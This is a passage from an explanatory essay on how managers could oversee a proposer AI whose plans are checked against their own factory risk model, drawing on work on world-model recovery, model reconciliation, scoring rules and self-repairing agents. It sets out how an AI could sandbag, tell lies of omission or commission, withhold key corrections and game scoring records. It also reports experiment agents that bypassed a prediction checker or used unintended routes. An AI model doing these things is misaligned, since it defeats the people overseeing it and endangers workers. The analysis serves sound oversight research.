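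If the true chance of a leak is 20%, a competent proposer presses red when $k$ is 5, because more than five leaks are almost certain, and green when $k$ is 40. The managers raise $k$ from 1 until the proposer switches to green. A perfect proposer switches at 20, because the chance of 20 or fewer leaks is 56% and the chance of 19 or fewer is 46%. The algorithm subtracts a half from 20 and divides by the 100 runs, which gives an estimate of 19.5%. The managers have found a large gap between the proposer's prediction and the checking model's without asking the proposer for a forecast.

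An imperfect proposer may switch too early or too late, which can make the estimate less exact. A hundred runs make a goal of depth 201. With a failure rate of 10%, the theorem guarantees that the managers' estimate of a 20% risk is within about 4 points of the true value, which is easily enough to distinguish it from the checking model's 0.3%. But for a 1% risk, the error could be about 1 point, so the estimate is useless for enforcing a 1% limit. Reducing that error to a tenth of a point would require goals about 22,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare events at all.

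They also prove that the method cannot work for agents that are only good at goals about the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. If all the actions are equally likely to succeed, the agent's choices are consistent with any probability of success.

The experiments used a simpler kind of bet, in which the proposer chooses which of two streaks to aim for, such as one run with a leak or seven clean runs in a row. If each run has a 20% chance of a leak, seven clean runs are slightly more likely than one leak (21% against 20%), but eight are less likely (17%). A perfect proposer that prefers seven clean runs to one leak, but one leak to eight clean runs, must put the chance of a leak per run between about 19% and 20%.

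Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
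| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals help, but not much beyond a depth of 50, probably because the questions can't recover what the agent never learned. The method recovered the probabilities fairly well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This is encouraging, since no real system is competent at everything. But the agents chose their actions by consulting an explicit model they had learned. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from choices alone, but not that it would work on a large network with no separate world model.

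A real plant would also have far too many states to check one by one. Thirty components that can each be on or off have over a billion combinations. The managers could limit their questions to the events that matter most for plan B, but they would have to name those events. The algorithm takes a state, an action and a next state as input, so they can use it to ask about vapour but not about a seal that nobody has listed.

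Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about things it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, but still requires goals about the real state of the world. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, it may pursue them perfectly without knowing the real state. In an environment where every state looks the same, for example, such an agent has no reason to learn how one state leads to another. The managers should therefore bet on whether vapour escapes. If they bet on the sensor's reading, they may learn only what the proposer expects the sensor to show, as with the camera in the vault.

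### A proposer that hides what it can do

Richens and colleagues hope that methods like theirs could help people oversee agents that know more than they do. But the theorem assumes that the agent pursues each goal competently. A proposer that recognises that the bets are meant to reveal what it knows could answer as if the checking model were right and press green every time. The estimate would then be 0.5%, the lowest the algorithm can give with a hundred runs, and the managers would conclude that the proposer agrees with their model.

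This proposer doesn't contradict the theorem, because it no longer meets the theorem's conditions. When $k$ is 10, green succeeds with probability 0.6% and red with probability 99.4%, so pressing green is a terrible way to pursue the goal. But the managers can't see that, because they would need to know the real chance of a leak, which is what they are trying to learn.

A proposer can also hide its knowledge by choosing at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that sometimes do this, but only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between red and green always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices contain no information. With a hundred runs and a 20% risk, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 7 points for a failure rate of 10% and about 11 points for 45%.

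The managers could discourage hiding by running a random selection of the bets on a test rig and rewarding the proposer when it wins. A proposer that pressed green at $k=10$ would almost always lose. But a hundred cold runs would produce about twenty leaks, so the managers would discover that problem without the proposer's answer. The benefit would come from the many other questions that they could have tested but didn't. Even so, a proposer may accept some losses on the test rig if it expects to gain more from plan B. The theorem shows that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour contains a model of its environment, but the managers can extract that model only if the agent shows them how it would really behave.

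### Testing more than one explanation

Suppose the proposer is honest and the form shows 20% against 0.5%. Someone has to find out why the figures differ, perhaps another AI system that can run simulations in the checking model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this step. The researchers tested nine image-capable models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and let them simulate actions before taking them.

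In the game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, but access to it lowered average success for six of the nine models by 4 to 8 percentage points. Average success rose by only 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and stayed the same for the ninth model. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of these tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them and had the largest drop. Results were even worse when the researchers required the models to simulate before acting.

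In another set of tasks, the models answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to simulate what a scene would look like. They mostly used it to confirm guesses they had already made. This helped when the simulation showed that a guess was wrong. But a wrong guess could produce a plausible simulation that matched it, and the model then kept its wrong answer. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help label why each simulation had helped or hurt, so their explanation is tentative. Newer models may do better than the ones they tested.

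They suggest that an agent should come up with several explanations, simulate each one and choose the one whose predictions best match what it observes. They haven't tested this. It could help in the factory, but the simulation may leave out what the proposer is worried about. Suppose a reviewer guesses that the proposer is worried about the relief valve sticking in the cold. The reviewer simulates plan B, sees the valve open normally and decides that the 20% must be a mistake. The simulation may be right about the valve, but it doesn't include the seal, so it can't show a problem there.

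A reviewer with several explanations would look for a test that distinguishes them. The engineers could pressurise the empty line, leave it in the cold overnight and check it with a second gauge. If the plant's own sensor is faulty, the two gauges will disagree. If the valve sticks, it won't open when they raise the pressure to its limit. If something is leaking, the pressure will fall more than the cold can explain. The checking model can simulate a faulty sensor or a stuck valve, but someone has to think of the leak, as the proposer already has.

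## How could the proposer submit corrections, and who should accept them?

The proposer could submit what it knows as a *correction* to the checking model, such as a rule that the line has a seal that can crack in the cold. Reviewers would then decide whether to accept it. Researchers in automated planning have worked out how a system can compute the changes that someone else's model needs, although their aim was to help robots explain themselves to people.

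### Explaining a plan by changing a model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a planner and a person with different models of the same task. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the cost, requirements and effects of every action. The planner's plan is the lowest-cost one in its own model, $M^R$ (R for robot), but looks wasteful or impossible in the person's model, $M^H$. An explanation is a set of changes to $M^H$, all of which agree with $M^R$. It is *complete* if the plan also has the lowest cost in the changed model.

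In their example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block across a room. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan is to pick up the block, tuck, drive and put the block down. The person knows none of this, so they see no reason for the tuck. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in their model. This explanation is *minimally complete* because no shorter one works.

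But suppose the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so the plan now seems to lack a step. A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the shortest one that still holds whatever true facts the person learns later. For Fetch it contains two facts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. If the person later learns that driving also requires a tucked arm, the plan still makes sense.

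To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and changes it to match the planner's, first one difference at a time, then in pairs, and so on. After each change it recomputes the optimal plan, and it stops when the planner's plan is optimal. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from the planner's model and changes differences back to match the person's. It looks for the largest set of differences that can be changed back, in any combination, while the plan stays optimal. The explanation is the remaining differences.

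In block-stacking tasks where the two models differed in ten places, complete explanations needed only two or three changes and monotonic ones three to five. But finding a minimally complete explanation took up to 1.9 hours with ten differences, compared with at most 19 seconds with three.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner can read the person's model. That is a strong assumption about a person, but the factory's checking model is a file that the proposer can be allowed to read. The method would then answer the managers' question about why the proposer prefers plan B to plan A, even though the checking model predicts an output of only 90 for plan B. Suppose the reason is that a cold line needs fewer stops for cleaning. Adding that one correction to the checking model raises plan B's predicted output to 130 and makes it the best plan that passes. The explanation is true, complete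 and as short as possible, but it leaves out the seal.

A monotonic explanation would be much more useful to the managers if a plan also had to stay under the 1% limit. No such explanation of plan B exists, because adding the seal later would make the plan fail. The managers could therefore require the proposer to show that no further true correction would block its plan. But they would need the proposer's full model to check that claim, and they don't have it.

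### Lies that are shorter than the truth

A planner that may submit false corrections has more ways to justify a plan. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot in a damaged building whose supervisor asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The supervisor's old map shows a direct route through a door, so the robot's detour looks odd. Rubble blocks the way in two places, and an honest explanation has to mention both. The robot could instead tell the supervisor that the door doesn't exist, or that rubble blocks it. Either lie justifies the detour with one correction instead of two.

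Chakraborti and Kambhampati call denying the door a *lie of omission*, because the robot removes something it knows to be real. Inventing rubble at the door is a *lie of commission*. In the factory, a proposer could submit a correction that deletes a known seal from the checking model or adds an extractor fan the plant doesn't have. Either could lower the predicted risk of plan B.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati treat omissions separately from other deceptions. In their example, a wall by the pool has also collapsed and seems to open a new route, but the robot doesn't mention it because the two piles of rubble are enough to justify the detour. When the supervisor later notices the gap in the wall, the robot has to explain that this route is blocked too. They point out that programmers would have to build in the other deceptions deliberately, while a robot leaves things out simply because it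 searches for a short explanation.

They also argue that lies are harder to compute, since a search for true explanations only has to consider the differences between two models, while a liar can change anything. This is limited reassurance, because the proposer needs only one lie that works, and in the pool example the lies are simpler than the truth. A trained proposer may also learn to lie without being programmed to, if lies get its plans approved. Training it on people's judgements of its behaviour might not prevent this, because some people may approve of the lies. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) put similar rescue scenarios to 147 people. Some accepted misleading a teammate for the team's benefit, and others rejected it.

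### When there is an exact system to test against

Engineers who verify computer hardware already repair models automatically, and they don't have to trust whoever suggests the repair. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method for designs with too many states to check one by one. A program builds a simpler model by merging states that look alike. It keeps every transition in the design, so the simpler model can do everything the design can and possibly more. If the simpler model never breaks a safety rule, the design never breaks it either.

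If the check fails, the program produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. It then tests whether the full design can follow those steps. If it can, the engineers have found a bug. If it can't, the counterexample is *spurious*, and the program splits one of the merged states to eliminate that counterexample, then checks again.

A traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. A simple model of it might merge green and yellow into one state called "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" leads to "go", and the model allows the light to stay in "go" forever. The real light can't do this, so the program separates green from yellow and can then prove that the light always returns to red. Clarke and colleagues used the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing checkers could not verify. After three refinements,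 the method found a subtle error in the design.

The factory has no exact description of the plant, so it could test a suspected error only by following the steps on the plant itself, which means running the line cold. The engineers' simple model includes everything the design can do, so its mistakes cause false alarms, which trigger repairs. The checking model can leave out things the plant can do. Because the seal is missing from it, a dangerous plan passes, and no failed check would lead anyone to look for the omission.

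### Adding a model can only raise the harm bound

The managers can get part of this protection back through the way they accept corrections. Let $S$ be their set of checking models. The harm bound for a plan $\pi$ is

$$h_S(\pi)=\max_{M\in S} P_M(\text{harm}\mid \pi).$$

If they add a model $N$ and keep all the old ones, the new bound is

$$h_{S\cup\{N\}}(\pi)=\max\{h_S(\pi),\,P_N(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\}\ \ge\ h_S(\pi).$$

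As with the proposer's own forecast, adding a model can't get a failing plan approved, no matter what the model contains or who wrote it. Removing or replacing a model can lower the bound.

Suppose someone adds a copy of the checking model that includes the seal. The proposer then submits another model, in which maintenance staff have fitted cold-proof seals and the risk of plan B is 0.5%.

| Models in the set | Harm bound, plan A | Harm bound, plan B | Does plan B pass? |
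|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Original, old seal | 0.8% | 20% | No |
| Original, old seal, new seal | 0.8% | 20% | No |
| Original, new seal | 0.8% | 0.5% | Yes |

Plan B stays blocked if the managers add the new-seal model to the set, but passes if they let it replace the old-seal model. The managers can therefore accept additions without knowing whether the added models are true, and check only removals and replacements. Here, someone should open the housing and look at the seal before deleting the old-seal model.

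An "addition" in this sense is a whole new model, not a new rule in an existing one. A new rule about an extractor fan makes a model longer but can lower its prediction of harm. Reviewers who accepted such a rule as an extra detail would be replacing the old model with a less cautious one. They should apply every correction to a copy and keep the original.

Keeping corrections in separate copies of the model also misses dangers that depend on more than one correction. Suppose one copy includes the leaking seal and another includes a lamp hot enough to ignite solvent vapour. Neither predicts an explosion, because that takes both the leak and the lamp, so the managers also need a copy with both corrections. Covering every combination doubles the number of copies with each correction, so ten corrections require 1,024 copies. A single copy with all ten isn't enough, since a false correction about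 a fan could hide the danger from the seal and the lamp.

### The cost of false alarms

A set that only grows will also block more and more good plans. If each added model wrongly blocks 2% of the good plans that the others let through, only about 36% of good plans still pass after fifty additions. The managers will therefore eventually have to judge which models to remove.

A proposer could also use false alarms to influence which plan the managers choose. Suppose the managers run the passing plan with the highest output in the original model, and plan A beats plan B by 100 to 90. If the proposer adds a false model in which plan A has a 5% risk of fire, plan A fails and the managers run plan B. This removes the safer plan without lowering plan B's harm bound, which was already below the limit. Two companies whose proposers compete for the same contract could block each other's plans in the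 same way.

Blocking every plan may be dangerous. A factory can usually stop its line, but a power grid has to keep running, and a hospital may depend on the medicine a factory makes. The managers need a fallback plan that they have examined especially carefully, and people who can investigate an alarm quickly. An unproven addition could block plans for, say, two weeks while engineers test it. If the addition then lapsed automatically, a proposer could wait for a true warning to expire, so removing an addition should require evidence against it.

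### Why an average gives less protection

The managers might prefer to average the models, so that one far-fetched addition couldn't block everything. In a Bayesian average, each model has a weight that reflects how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the data since. The weights add up to one. If a new model gets weight $w$ and puts the risk of harm at $p$, the average changes from $\bar h$ to

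$$\bar h' = (1-w)\bar h + wp.$$

The average falls whenever $p$ is less than $\bar h$, so an addition can now get a plan approved.

Suppose the original model and the old-seal model have equal weights. Their average for plan B is 10.25%, and the plan fails. The proposer then submits a third model that describes the pumps more accurately but has no seal. It starts with the same weight as each of the others and predicts the plant's logs fifty times better, so the weights become 1/52, 1/52 and 50/52. The new average is

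$$\frac{0.5\%+20\%+50\times 0.5\%}{52}\approx 0.88\%,$$

and plan B passes. The logs contain no evidence against the seal. The seal model has lost its influence because of a true correction about pumps.

Combining the corrections helps here too. If the managers also apply the pump correction to the old-seal model, that version predicts the logs as well as the version without a seal, and the average returns to 10.25%. But they must remember to do this for every correction, and a proposer that writes whole models can make them hard to combine. Bengio's cautious harm bound, which takes a maximum over only the more plausible models, can have the same problem if a new model pushes an old one below the plausibility cut-off.

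### True corrections that leave out the seal

The pump correction was accurate, and it got plan B approved. A proposer could also submit dozens of accurate corrections while withholding the one that would block its next plan. Testing each submitted correction would not reveal the omission.

Suppose the proposer knows of thirty exploitable errors in the checking model. The best safe plan produces 100 units. The error about the seal allows plan B, which produces 130, and each of the other errors allows a dangerous plan that produces between 101 and 129. If the proposer reports only the other 29 errors, the managers fix almost everything wrong with their model, but the factory still runs plan B. The model may be much more accurate on average, but the next plan is just as dangerous as before.

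If the proposer reports only the seal, plan B fails. The proposer searches again and submits the plan that produces 129 units, which is only one unit fewer and still endangers the factory. Each further repair would lead the proposer to the next-best error on the list. The managers are safe from these plans only when they have repaired all thirty errors, and they don't know that there are thirty. A repair may also be slightly wrong and give the search something new to exploit.

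A long record of accurate corrections is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. If an honest proposer and a selective one would both have submitted the same 29 corrections, the record doesn't help the managers tell them apart. It does show that the proposer knows the plant well, which is a reason to worry more about what it might be withholding. The managers could learn something from a correction that sets the proposer back a lot, such as one that blocks its best plan when it has no close substitute, but they would need to know which plans it had available.

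They could also ask for corrections before they announce the next job, which would make it harder for the proposer to know which error will be valuable. It could still withhold errors that are useful in many jobs, such as one about the seal, which matters in every job that can run cold.

### Who should check a correction

Reviewers can most easily test whether a submitted correction is true by using held-out data, which are records the proposer hasn't seen. They compare how well the corrected model and the old model predict those records. In the factory, the proposer may have learned from all the old logs, so the reviewers should use records made after it submitted the correction.

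This works well for pumps, which run every day, but badly for the seal, because models with and without the seal make the same predictions for a warm line. Even if the new records include five runs at plan B's temperature, each with a 20% chance of a crack, there is a 33% chance that none of them shows a problem. Reviewers who accept only corrections that improve predictions on ordinary data would accept the correction about the pumps and reject the one about the seal.

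Reviewers can get better evidence from an experiment if they choose it themselves. They should test where the old and corrected models disagree most, under the conditions of the plan they are about to approve. If the proposer chooses the conditions, it can try to get the seal deleted from the model by running the line slightly cool and reporting that nothing cracked. Two clean runs at plan B's temperature would happen 64% of the time even if the seal is dangerous, so a rule that deletes a warning after two clean runs would usually delete it even when it is true. The fourteen runs that favour the harmless forecast by about 21 to 1 are a more reasonable minimum.

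Fixed code can apply such rules consistently, and persuasive arguments don't affect it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent on this principle in *EvoBelief*. A language model chooses the agent's actions, but ordinary code determines what the agent may treat as established knowledge. Each hypothesis has the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then it will observe $Y$". For example, a hypothesis might be that if a sample is a certain compound and the agent heats it above 80 °C, the agent will observe it break down.

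Before an experiment starts, the code fixes what would count for or against the hypothesis. The observation that suggested the hypothesis can't establish it on its own. In most settings, a rule can guide later plans only after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two different episodes. At least one of those results must also be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced. Several measurements from one experiment count as a single test. The code keeps a permanent record of the evidence and narrows, suspends or retires the rule when counterexamples appear.

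Wang and colleagues compared the agent with a version that couldn't use learned rules. On simulated household tasks, the learned rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. In a set of grid puzzles, the key that opened a door changed halfway through without warning. The agent retired its old rule, experimented again and recovered. On new layouts, it solved 70% of the puzzles, compared with 1% for the version without rules. When the researchers switched off the agent's experiments, the important rules never received enough independent support, and the agent did no better than the version without rules.

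The factory shouldn't copy EvoBelief's rule about evidence unchanged. EvoBelief doesn't plan with a hypothesis until the hypothesis has passed its tests. For a warning about the seal, that would mean running the line cold until the seal had cracked more than once. It is safer to let a warning block plans immediately and to require independent tests before anyone removes it. The code would also have to account for chance. If the seal cracks in one run out of five, there are four clean runs for every crack, and a simple count of counterexamples might remove the warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests.

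Unlike fixed code, human reviewers can open the housing, telephone the manufacturer or ask why a correction about pumps arrived an hour before a plan to run the line cold. They can also find a correction suspicious because no known mechanism would produce the effect it describes. But a proposer that has studied the reviewers may know which explanations they like, and some corrections may be too complicated for them to follow. The managers could have code enforce the evidence needed for a removal and keep the old models, while people choose the experiments and look for what the form and the logs leave out. A proposer could learn the code's thresholds, but that is less dangerous if it doesn't control the tests.

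### Systems that repair their own models

Other recent systems write the whole world model as a program and rewrite it when its predictions fail. Researchers have tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The official score rewards solving the games in as few actions as people need.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent maintain a Python model of each game. A verifier checked that the model still reproduced every recorded observation. Another program carried out the agent's plans one step at a time and compared each new screen with the prediction. At the first difference, it stopped the plan and saved the details, and the agent had to repair its model. Rodionov also repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with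 simpler general rules, because a model that merely lists past observations won't predict new ones. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on average, compared with 8 games and 41% with GPT-5.4.

However, Rodionov's agent could bypass the program that checked its predictions by sending moves directly to the game. It was instructed not to, but nothing else prevented it. Some agents in earlier versions did use routes the researcher hadn't intended. One apparently downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet, and another appears to have opened a second copy of the game to try out moves. The factory's check would have to control the machinery, so that no plan could run unchecked.

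*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) addresses the harder problem of a model that lacks the concepts it needs. The system keeps a Python model and notes in ordinary language, which can hold half-formed ideas such as "the colour of this object may matter". When a prediction fails, the system stops its plan, briefly collects related failures and rewrites the Python model until it fits everything observed so far. The system solved 20 of the 25 public games and raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78%.

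Courtis and colleagues noticed that looking for failures while pursuing a goal isn't enough. If the model doesn't represent some mechanism, the system can't use the model to plan a way to use or test it. Their system therefore counts the outcomes of each action on each type of object under the same recorded conditions. If the outcomes vary in a game with no randomness, the model must be missing a distinction, so the system explores those cases. Removing this part lowered the system's score by 20 points.

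A similar count could point towards the seal. If vapour appears on some cold runs and not on others with identical settings, something outside the model may be responsible. In a real plant the difference could also be chance, and somebody has to run the line cold and measure vapour to get the count. The count would miss the slow lung damage if nobody examined the workers.

All these systems learn from failures that they can observe and, usually, repeat. A system that loses a game loses some points and restarts, whereas the factory's managers may learn about the seal from an injury. The systems also have no reason to hide failures from the program that repairs the model, because they use that model to plan and do better when it is right. But the factory's proposer already has its own better forecast. It can lose up to 30 units of output by helping to repair the managers' model, and so far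 nobody has offered it a reward for accuracy.

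## Can rewards for accurate forecasts make the proposer honest?

The managers could reward the proposer for accuracy as well as for output. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters can't expect a higher reward than they would get by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. Strictness matters because paying five dollars for any forecast is also proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

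The best-known strictly proper rule is quadratic. Suppose the proposer reports a probability $r$ that a plan will hurt someone. The managers then run the plan and record $y=1$ if someone is hurt and $y=0$ if not, and the proposer loses $(r-y)^2$. If it believes that the true probability is $q$, its expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = r^2-2qr+q = (r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't contain $r$, so the report affects only the first term, which is smallest at $r=q$. For plan B, where $q$ is 20%, the expected loss is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.196 for a report of 1%.

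Even an honest forecaster expects to lose $q(1-q)$, because the outcome is uncertain. This expected loss is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when $q$ is 50%. It is harmless as long as the forecaster has no influence on $q$.

### What approval is worth

The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. An expert with a stake in the decision has an incentive to misreport, as Boutilier notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011).

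Suppose the proposer gains $V$ if the managers approve plan B, and they approve it only if the reported risk is at most 1%. Let $w$ be the weight on accuracy, so that a loss of 1 under the quadratic rule costs the proposer $w$ units of reward. If it honestly reports 20%, the managers reject the plan, nobody ever scores the forecast, and the proposer gets nothing. If it reports 1%, it expects $V-0.196w$. Honesty pays better only if

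$$w>\frac{V}{0.196}\approx 5.1V.$$

In the factory $V$ is the 30 extra units of output, so the weight has to be above 153. (It has to be about 159 if the managers also score the honest forecast for plan A, which runs instead.)

Discouraging plans that are only a little too dangerous takes a larger weight. The expected loss from reporting 1% is $0.98q+0.0001$, so the weight must exceed about $51V$ for a true risk of 2%, and about $101V$ for one barely over the limit. But a large weight also discourages safe plans, because even honest forecasts have an expected loss. At $200V$, a proposer that honestly forecasts 0.8% loses about $1.6V$ on average, which is more than it gains from approval. Since $V$ differs from plan to plan, any single weight will be too low for some plans and too high for others.

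The forecast has surprisingly little effect in this calculation. A proposer that reported 1% loses $0.98w$ if someone is hurt and almost nothing otherwise, so the rule is close to a fixed penalty of $w$ for each harmful plan. A fixed penalty with a weight of $5V$ would deter plan B without any forecast. A deterred proposer can then submit plan A and never tell the managers about the seal.

Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for whatever it loses when the decision goes against it, so that only the score influences its report. In his model, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the event being forecast doesn't depend on the decision, so the forecast can always be scored. The managers would need a similar event, so they could ask how likely a spare seal is to crack in a freezer at plan B's temperature, and run the test whether or not they approve the plan. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026)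 includes such proxies among the known ways to keep scoring honest when advice determines what people observe. Without an independent test, a proposer that gets 30 units for each rejected plan can invent dangerous plans to collect the compensation. The managers also can't ask about the seal unless someone has mentioned it, though they could ask about vapour on an empty test rig instead.

### When nobody records the harm

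The score depends on $y$, which is an entry in a record. If the harm is never recorded, $y$ is always 0, the loss is $r^2$, and a report of zero has a loss of zero. This would happen with the slow lung damage if nobody examined the workers.

If the record includes only a share $c$ of the harm, the same identity holds with $cq$ in place of $q$, and the best report is $cq$. When the record includes one case in twenty, the best report for plan B is 1%, and the plan passes. The proposer has given a perfectly calibrated forecast of the record, just as the predictor in the SmartVault correctly predicted the video. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models already learn from a strictly proper rule, since their usual training loss is the logarithmic one. That rule rewards predicting the text that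 people wrote, including their mistakes.

Rewarding accuracy can also make the record worse. With a complete record, the proposer loses $0.16w$ on average when it forecasts honestly for plan B. If the plan comes with a new incident form that hides the leaks, the entry is certain to be zero, so the proposer can forecast zero and lose nothing. It would gain from the new form even if approval were worth nothing to it.

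Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, offer a correction for this second problem. They estimate the unavoidable part of the loss and subtract it. If a plan runs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of the runs cause harm, a forecaster who reported $r$ loses

$$(\hat p-r)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

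On average this equals $(q-r)^2$, so an honest forecast has an expected loss of zero whether the event is certain or has a 50% chance. Computing the loss requires running the plan at least twice. The proposer no longer gains from a predictable record, but it is still rewarded for forecasting the record rather than the harm.

Audits can help where harm leaves traces. Suppose doctors examine the workers after one plan in ten, chosen at random, and the managers score only the forecasts for those plans and multiply the penalties by ten. The proposer then expects the same penalty as if the doctors had examined the workers after every plan. This works only if the proposer can't tell which plans the doctors will check and the doctors can recognise the damage.

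Some harm removes the people who would apply the penalty, or their power to do so. A fire might bankrupt the company, or a much more capable proposer might end up in control of the accounts. Suppose the managers can still score the forecast after a disaster with probability $s$. The expected loss is then

$$qs(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2.$$

If $s$ is zero, only the second term is left and the best report is zero, as if nobody had recorded the harm. If $s$ is 10%, a false report of 1% on plan B lowers the expected forecast reward by about $0.02w$, so the weight has to exceed $51V$ instead of $5.1V$ to deter it. The worst accidents will tend to have the lowest $s$, and no weight is large enough when $s$ is zero.

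One way around this is to collect the penalty first. The proposer would hand over a deposit and get it back after, say, a year without harm. For plan B, a deposit of more than $5V$ would be enough, provided the harm shows up within the year. This works for a contractor with savings, but it is much less clear what an AI system could deposit.

### Forecasts for plans that nobody runs

Even if the proposer gains nothing from approval and every harm gets recorded, scoring its forecasts can still fail to make it honest, because the forecasts decide which plan runs.

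Say the managers have a late order and can add either a night shift or a weekend shift. The night shift has a 50% chance of meeting the deadline, and the weekend shift has a 25% chance. The managers will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the proposer is honest, the managers choose the night shift, and the proposer's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the night shift and 25% for the weekend shift, they choose the weekend shift, and its expected loss is about 0.19. The proposer is never penalised for lying about the night shift, because the night shift never happens.

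The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010). As Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to a single expert's forecasts, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid the problem. An accurate forecaster scores better on predictable actions, so it will steer people towards them.

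For forecasts of harm, this bias usually favors safer plans. When the risk of harm is below 50%, lowering it also makes the outcome more predictable, so a proposer rewarded only for accurate harm forecasts would prefer plan A to plan B. But the managers also choose plans by output and deadlines, and on those measures the more predictable plan may be the worse one.

The managers want corrections to the checking model's forecast, but rewarding the proposer for how much it improves on that forecast can give it a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert gets no reward because it hasn't improved the wind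 forecast. If the expert gives the same solar forecast but claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

In the factory, the proposer's forecast for plan B is much more accurate than the checking model's, but its forecast for plan A is no more accurate. The proposer earns a reward for the better forecast only if the managers run plan B. Rewarding corrections in this way gives the proposer a reason to want the managers to run the plan whose risk the checking model gets wrong.

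### Running a dangerous plan at random

Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose the action at random, with some chance for every action, and divide each score by the chance of the action that came up. Suppose the managers run plan A with probability 99% and plan B with probability 1%. They divide the loss on plan A by 0.99 and the loss on plan B by 0.01. Writing $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the expected losses on the two forecasts, the proposer expects to lose

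$$0.99\times\frac{L_A}{0.99}+0.01\times\frac{L_B}{0.01}=L_A+L_B.$$

The chances of each plan being chosen cancel out, so the proposer can't improve its score by influencing the choice, and it does best by being honest about both plans. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

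They also prove that every action must have some chance of being taken if the expected score is not to depend on how the decision maker chooses. If plan B never runs, two proposers with opposite beliefs about it would expect the same score from any given report, so the rule can't lead both to tell the truth.

This restores honesty for a proposer that cares only about its score. If approval is also worth $V$, a false report of 1% raises plan B's chance of running from 1% to 99% and gains the proposer $0.98V$. The false report lowers its expected reward from the score by only $(0.20-0.01)^2w$, or about $0.036w$, because an honest report now also incurs the unavoidable loss. The weight $w$ therefore has to exceed about $27V$, five times as much as before. In return, the managers get an honest forecast for a plan they would like to reject.

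They also have to run that plan now and then. The lottery's total risk is $0.99\times0.8\%+0.01\times20\%$, or 0.99%, which is just inside the factory's limit. A second plan like B, also with a 1% chance, would push the total over the limit. And when the lottery picks plan B, somebody has to start the line in the cold, with people in the hall, after the proposer has truthfully warned of a one in five chance of hurting them. Most managers would refuse, and probably should. If the proposer foresees this, it has no reason to be honest about plan B, because the plan will never run. Chen and colleagues themselves call the commitment to run such plans "possibly noncredible".

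A smaller chance makes the commitment easier to keep but makes the scores vary more. At one in a million, the proposer would lose $640{,}000w$ if it honestly forecast a 20% risk of an accident and the accident happened. Hudson adds that a system trained this way would need more and more data as the chances shrink, and that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. For a plan that might destroy a city, it is hard to see what chance would be acceptable.

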